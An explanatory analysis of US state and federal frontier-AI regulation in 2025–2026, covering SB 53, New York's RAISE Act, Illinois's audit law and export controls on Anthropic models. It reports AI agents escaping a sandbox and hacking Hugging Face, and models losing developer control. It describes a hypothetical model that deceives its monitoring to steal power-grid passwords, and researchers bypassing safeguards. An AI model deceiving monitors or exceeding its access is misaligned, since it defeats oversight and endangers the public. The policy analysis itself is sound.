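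When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a *transparency report*. Smaller frontier developers only have to list a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outsiders took part in the assessments. They can include all this in the longer document they usually publish with a new model. The report can appear on the same day as the model, so nobody outside the company has to see it beforehand.

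A limited release can also trigger the duty. Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview would probably count as deployment.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. The EU's rules have no equally clear counterpart. If a model started to automate much of its developer's research, these summaries might be the first official sign of it, months before any release. But they are confidential, and SB 53 gives the Office no power to demand the test results behind them.

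Developers can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, described trade-secret claims as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees are the people most likely to notice when a company isn't following its framework. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a *covered employee* who has reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing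 evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition covers a safety tester, but it may not cover an engineer on the training team who discovers that a published risk assessment is false. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but they would have to know which of the two laws applied to them before deciding whether to risk reporting.

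### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute recognises four kinds:

| Incident | Does someone have to be hurt? |
|---|---|
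| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them out of the company | Yes, it must result in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, property damage can be enough |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, it must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

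Under the first definition, if a thief copied the weights of the world's best hacking model, the developer wouldn't have to tell California until someone got hurt. In the EU, the same theft could require a report within five days. California's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover a stolen model that could kill people next week but hasn't hurt anyone yet.

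The casualty figure creates another gap by leaving room to argue over whether a deadly incident had to be reported, which is strange for a reporting law. Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and kills 30 people. Nobody stole the model's weights and the developer never lost control of it, so the case depends on the second category. The developer might argue that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 casualties, so none had materialised. A prosecutor could answer that the weapon might easily have killed 60.

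The fourth category is the only one that can give the state a warning before any damage. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so that developers can try to make a model lie without reporting each lie. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested. The article described the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but that test measured hacking ability and wasn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its own developer.

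The public won't see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. It can share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

### Small penalties and no power to stop a model

A large developer can pay up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about its framework, and breaking the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company just above the revenue line, the maximum is

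$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine a company of that size roughly 600 times as much. The statute doesn't define a single violation, so a court might count each false statement separately, but even a long list would cost a leading developer very little. The prospect of a public trial about broken safety promises is probably a stronger deterrent, especially for a company that sells to banks and hospitals.

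SB 53 also sets no safety standard of its own. A framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, but the law doesn't limit how high they can be. It also has to describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but no outsider has to approve the result. A company with a lax framework could therefore follow it and release a dangerous model without violating these duties. Even the developer of a superintelligence would only have to publish a framework and a transparency report, and could release the system the same day. SB 53 gives no one a power like the European Commission's to withdraw a model from sale.

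SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further. It would have made developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". SB 53 is also limited to very large models, so his objection also applies to the law he later signed.

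After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would build SB 53 around the group's advice. The Center for AI Safety still called the bill a "weaker sequel" in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened it further after lobbying by the technology industry.

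### Enforcement in 2026

The duty to publish a safety framework changed little for the leading developers, which already had them. It was harder to tell whether they were following their frameworks. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). OpenAI rejected the allegation. The group could publicise its complaint but couldn't sue for the law's penalties.

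That left the matter to Attorney General Rob Bonta, who was hiring for this kind of work. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that his office was expanding its expertise through an AI oversight programme.

The Hugging Face break-in in July was the law's first serious test, and the state said the reporting duty didn't apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that the legislature hadn't meant every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in effect for seven months by then, and a committee chair should have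 been able to find out in that time.

Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he demanded records from OpenAI, while his department continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards or monitoring.

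The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and aren't specific to AI. Its title page doesn't cite SB 53. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because a business practice that violates another law can also count as unfair competition in California. Some of the allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53, including the claims that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and didn't follow its own internal policies.

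Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the state learned about most of these events through an investigation, while a reporting law was already in force. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents and answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

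By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed several more AI laws from that year's legislative session, on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the break-in. Newsom's office told critics that the legislature had designed the law to adapt to new threats. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year and recommend changes, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that mattered in July.

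### The argument over transparency

Supporters of SB 53 see disclosure as a way to learn what stricter rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, warns that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Because developers have most of the technical knowledge, the report favours letting them design their own precautions, making them publish the evidence, and giving officials the means to check it. Its contributors know the subject well, but several have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, which is relevant when weighing the report's recommendations.

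*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic's experience supports this view, since the company dropped its sixfold safety buffer after about a year. If California had written that number into law, developers might still be running tests that their scientists no longer believed in.

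But an argument for learning first depends on the state receiving the information. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law included no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quoted Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Events in 2026 largely support the objection. The state learned of the break-in from public disclosures, and Bonta says he has struggled to get the details even with subpoenas.

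Much of this problem comes from how California wrote the law, and another transparency law could avoid it. The legislature could require companies to report stolen weights and escaped agents even if no one was hurt, while still letting them choose their own safeguards. It could also let officials examine the tests behind a risk assessment. Ziosi similarly recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

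Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks its audits could have pushed companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models. An auditor might well have noticed weak monitoring. The shutdown requirement would probably have helped less, because a company can't shut down agents it doesn't know have escaped, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

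Even with better reporting, a company might disclose a serious danger and release the model anyway. Disclosing the danger honestly would satisfy many of the company's duties under SB 53. Its own framework might require it to stop, but if not, SB 53 would give the Office of Emergency Services no power to delay the release, even if the office read the assessment and agreed that the model was dangerous.

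## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York came closer than California to giving itself the power to stop a model's release. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that adds annual audits but also doesn't include a power to stop a release.

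### How the prohibition disappeared

The original bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". *Critical harm* meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that the model committed without meaningful human intervention. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an *injunction*, an order to do or stop something, so a judge could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

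The bill's definition of deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it. A company could not have avoided the prohibition by keeping a dangerous model in-house and using it for everyday work. It is less clear whether the prohibition would have applied to using the model to help build its successor. The exception covered developing "the frontier model", and a court might have decided that this did not include the next model. In that case, New York could have intervened in recursive self-improvement before any release.

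Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the prohibition first among the bill's main differences from California's law. Hochul's main complaint was vagueness. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties on developers of large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because the bill didn't explain how likely a disaster had to be before the risk became unreasonable. American courts apply similar standards to carmakers and doctors, but usually after an accident, when they can examine what went wrong. Under this bill, a judge might have had to predict a disaster from a model's scores on virology tests. The legislature could have kept the prohibition and let an agency define the unacceptable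 level of risk.

The New York State Legislature gave up the prohibition in a bargain with Governor Hochul, who had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a near-copy of California's SB 53, and that legislators then won back several stronger provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that in such bargains the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce another containing the agreed changes. The legislature repealed the whole 2025 text and replaced it with the new one.

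| | June 2025 bill | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No prohibition |
| Injunctions | Available | Not provided for |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
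| Theft of weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |

City & State describes what remains of the prohibition as a warning in the developer's safety plan, but the amended text requires even less. A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the Act doesn't specify what the company should decide. If the company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

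The change in scope helps well-funded companies with few sales. A start-up with no revenue that spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the 2025 bill. Under the amended Act, as in California, it would have only a smaller developer's lighter duties and face none of the Attorney General's penalties.

The amended Act is stricter because its casualty threshold is lower and it no longer includes a demanding test for harm that another person inflicts with a model's help. The original bill required such harm to be a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A company could have used this language to argue that a terrorist's attack was possible but not probable. New York dropped the language, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). These improvements broaden the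 definition of a catastrophe, but they aren't a substitute for a power to prevent one.

### What New York adds to California's rules

Most of the amended RAISE Act follows SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk. The most obvious difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California allows 15 days. New York copied California's four categories of incident, so New York will receive reports sooner, but about the same narrow set of events.

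Large developers must also describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle each risk, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A regulator could use the "in detail" wording against a company that publishes a page of generalities.

The larger difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act and can consider requiring more reporting or publication. For instance, it could make companies send it their frameworks or explain what they changed after an incident. It could probably also ask for the test results behind a risk assessment, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot demand under SB 53. New York could therefore fix some weaknesses without new legislation.

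The Act's rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication, not technical safeguards. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but a company would have a good argument that this needed a new law. The same argument would apply if the office tried to restore the prohibition on dangerous releases.

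#### Owners, fees and fines

Large developers must also register under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). They must file a statement with their addresses, three contacts and their main owners, and renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half of it, so many public companies will have nobody to name.

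Registered companies pay the full cost of administering the Act, which doesn't specify how to divide that cost among them. This should protect the office that administers the Act from some of the budget problems of the EU's AI Office, provided that New York is willing to charge enough to hire good staff.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement and payment of its share. This is the closest the amended Act comes to a power to stop, and it concerns paperwork, not danger. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or

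365 × $1,000 = $365,000

a year, plus any unpaid fees. For more serious violations, such as failing to report an incident or making a false statement about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

New York's RAISE Act leaves out one useful part of California's law, the protection for whistleblowers. An employee in New York who wants to report a false risk assessment has to rely on other laws.

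#### Preparing for January 2027

Hochul announced the new office's first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before the Act takes effect. The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January.

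Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help other investigators and propose new policies. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, but was still hiring the rest of the staff six weeks before the law's start date. The state is probably ready to register companies, but is less certain to have enough experts soon to question what they submit.

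### Illinois and its compulsory audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had strong support from both parties. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. The law covers the same models and large developers as California's law.

The Act takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must register and pay fees much as in New York. They have until 1 January 2028 to adopt a safety framework and begin annual audits. A company that becomes a large developer after that date, or shortly before it, gets 90 days before the audit duty starts.

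Illinois was the first state to require these audits. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of the documents it publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. To protect secrets, it can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

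The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. A company that skips the audit risks the same penalties as in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue for them.

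Audits could solve one of SB 53's main problems: nobody regularly checks whether a company follows its framework. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on a virology test. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test properly and added the safeguards, but the company can pass the audit even if a model that scores 60% would already be dangerous. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes the audits as checking companies against their own standards.

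The audit is also limited to the section of the statute on frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would check the company's procedures for handling incidents but would not necessarily look for incidents it had failed to report. Some summaries suggest a broader audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations.

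It may also be hard to find auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that Illinois has required an audit from "a profession that does not exist". Accountants have long-established standards for checking a company's finances, but nothing comparable for checking whether a laboratory tested a model for sabotage. Illinois has given the profession about 18 months to develop, and companies will have to pay for audits, so some firms will surely offer them. The early audits could still be poor, particularly if auditors avoid upsetting their clients in order to be hired again the next year.

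Illinois did better than California on whistleblowers. Its special protections cover only safety staff, as California's do, but the legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith.

### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
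| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual compliance audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Mainly for safety staff | None | For all employees |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to stop a dangerous release | No | No | No |

John Bailey's report for AEI groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes support this, though the Illinois audits go beyond transparency because an outsider has to check what a company has disclosed. Levi and colleagues call the state laws a patchwork, but their summary still lists the 100-person threshold and the $100 million computing cost that New York had repealed. Without those provisions, the laws' definitions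 match almost exactly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) more accurately calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models across the country. A company can write one framework detailed enough for New York, have it audited for Illinois, and also use it in California.

Copying has left all three states with the same gaps. None of them requires a developer to report stolen weights if nobody gets hurt, whereas the June 2025 bill would probably have required a report to New York within 72 hours.

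### A reportable incident on a Monday morning

Suppose a large developer operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that a model doing routine programming inside the company has deceived the company's monitoring system and secretly collected passwords for a power grid. Nobody has been hurt, and the company wasn't testing whether the model would deceive it. If the passwords materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, this is a critical safety incident under all three states' laws.

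| State | Where to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March |

The report can be short. The New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026) requires New York's form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. California and Illinois ask for the same information. The company may amend its report later but doesn't have to file a final one, as it would in the EU.

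If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because the model is about to cut power to a hospital, the company must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours (by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March). This rule applies in all three states.

The company could have less time than it thinks. If its engineers had already seen enough evidence for a reasonable belief at 4 p.m. on Friday 26 February, the reports to New York and Illinois would be due at 4 p.m. that Monday. A company that doesn't read its security alerts over the weekend could lose most of the 72 hours. If it missed the deadline in all three states, its maximum penalty for a first violation in each would be

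3 × $1 million = $3 million.

New York could also warn other governments before California's deadline, because its office may choose to send incident reports to other governmental bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing these confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. In this example, California could learn about the stolen passwords up to 12 days before the company had to report them there.

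## Federal powers and bills in the United States

The three state laws give nobody the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to take two models off the market in a single evening. Congress had never passed a law for that purpose, and export controls exist mainly to keep American technology from foreign armies and weapons programmes. Members of Congress have proposed several powers designed for AI, but none had become law by December 2026.

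### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. A small number of organisations in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to use for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's foreign employees, and that the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

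The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. For example, it might know the billing address of a hospital in Ohio, but not which of the hospital's programmers were Canadian. The company therefore suspended both models for everyone. They were already offline when the Associated Press reported the order about five hours after the letter arrived (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

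#### What worried the government

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials decided to restrict access after learning of this, and President Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

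Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and another source said it had dismissed the government's first warnings. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

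The administration and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the bypass was. Administration officials believed it gave access to Mythos's full hacking ability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had found no new flaws and had used known ones and code in which they had planted flaws. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company, and the government has not published its own.

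#### Is using a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, these letters usually require a maker of chips or chipmaking equipment to get a licence for sales to specific buyers, often in China, that may be involved in weapons programmes. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

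Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The department did not explain how that regulation could justify a rule for all foreigners, or which military use it feared. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

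The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a *deemed export*. But a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the weights or source code. The government decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

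The best counterargument is *distillation*, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough answers could transfer much of the model's ability, even if no single answer does. Harvard Law Review replies by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. It would be strange to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

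Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the department twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. He said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require it.

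#### How the department lifted the order

On 26 June the department allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after 19 days offline.

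Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is right, it weakens the department's case for the order, which was issued because of doubts about the old safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic's duty to report misuse therefore comes from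 a letter, not a statute.

#### A fast power with the wrong target

The order worked quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a product with hundreds of millions of users, on the evening it got the letter. The European Commission, by contrast, has to evaluate a model and find a serious and substantiated concern before it can order measures against a systemic risk. If criminals had really been using Fable 5 to attack hospitals, the faster withdrawal could have mattered a great deal.

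But a user's nationality has little to do with the danger. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital's network could not. The order led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. A company that checked passports could have complied and kept selling to Americans.

Export controls would also be a poor way to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The letter did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally or from training stronger ones. Publishing the weights might weaken the government's position, because the export rules exempt software already widely disseminated.

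Developers also had no published test to pass. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

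Secrecy also made it harder to rule out some observers' suspicion that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. A common test for all developers would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

In the department's defence, it had few other options. Just Security points out that the government may have to rely on private letters of this kind unless it is willing to adopt broader safety rules. Officials who believe a model is dangerous will probably use the only legal tool they have, even if it is poorly suited to the problem.

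### Voluntary reviews before release

The government was already testing models before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and other large developers joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that have never been released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

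President Trump set up a more formal system on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners might include power grid operators, so that they can fix their software before attackers get a similar tool.

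The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not become a covered model through this process.

#### How voluntary are they?

The executive order explicitly bars its use to create mandatory licensing or approval for new models, but a company that refuses a review still takes a considerable risk. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the order's first test case.

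Officials also describe releases in terms that resemble licensing. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

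A voluntary system backed by threats has some of the disadvantages of licensing without its safeguards. A company that applies for a licence normally knows the criteria and can challenge a refusal, but one that receives an informal request to delay a model has no formal decision to appeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

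#### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the detailed framework on 1 August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies three days later. The companies agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, and outsiders know about it mainly from leaks.

According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either the abilities or the risks. Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a group of officials from across the administration conducts the review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

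The developer's own employees would also have limited access during the review. This is one of the few American rules that restrict internal use, but the restriction would start only when the review does. A company that submits a model in August could already have spent five months using it to write code for its successor.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. This is a mistake, because a review before release is more valuable when the developer can't withdraw or repair the model afterwards. It also means the framework doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although their developers would have little reason to volunteer for review.

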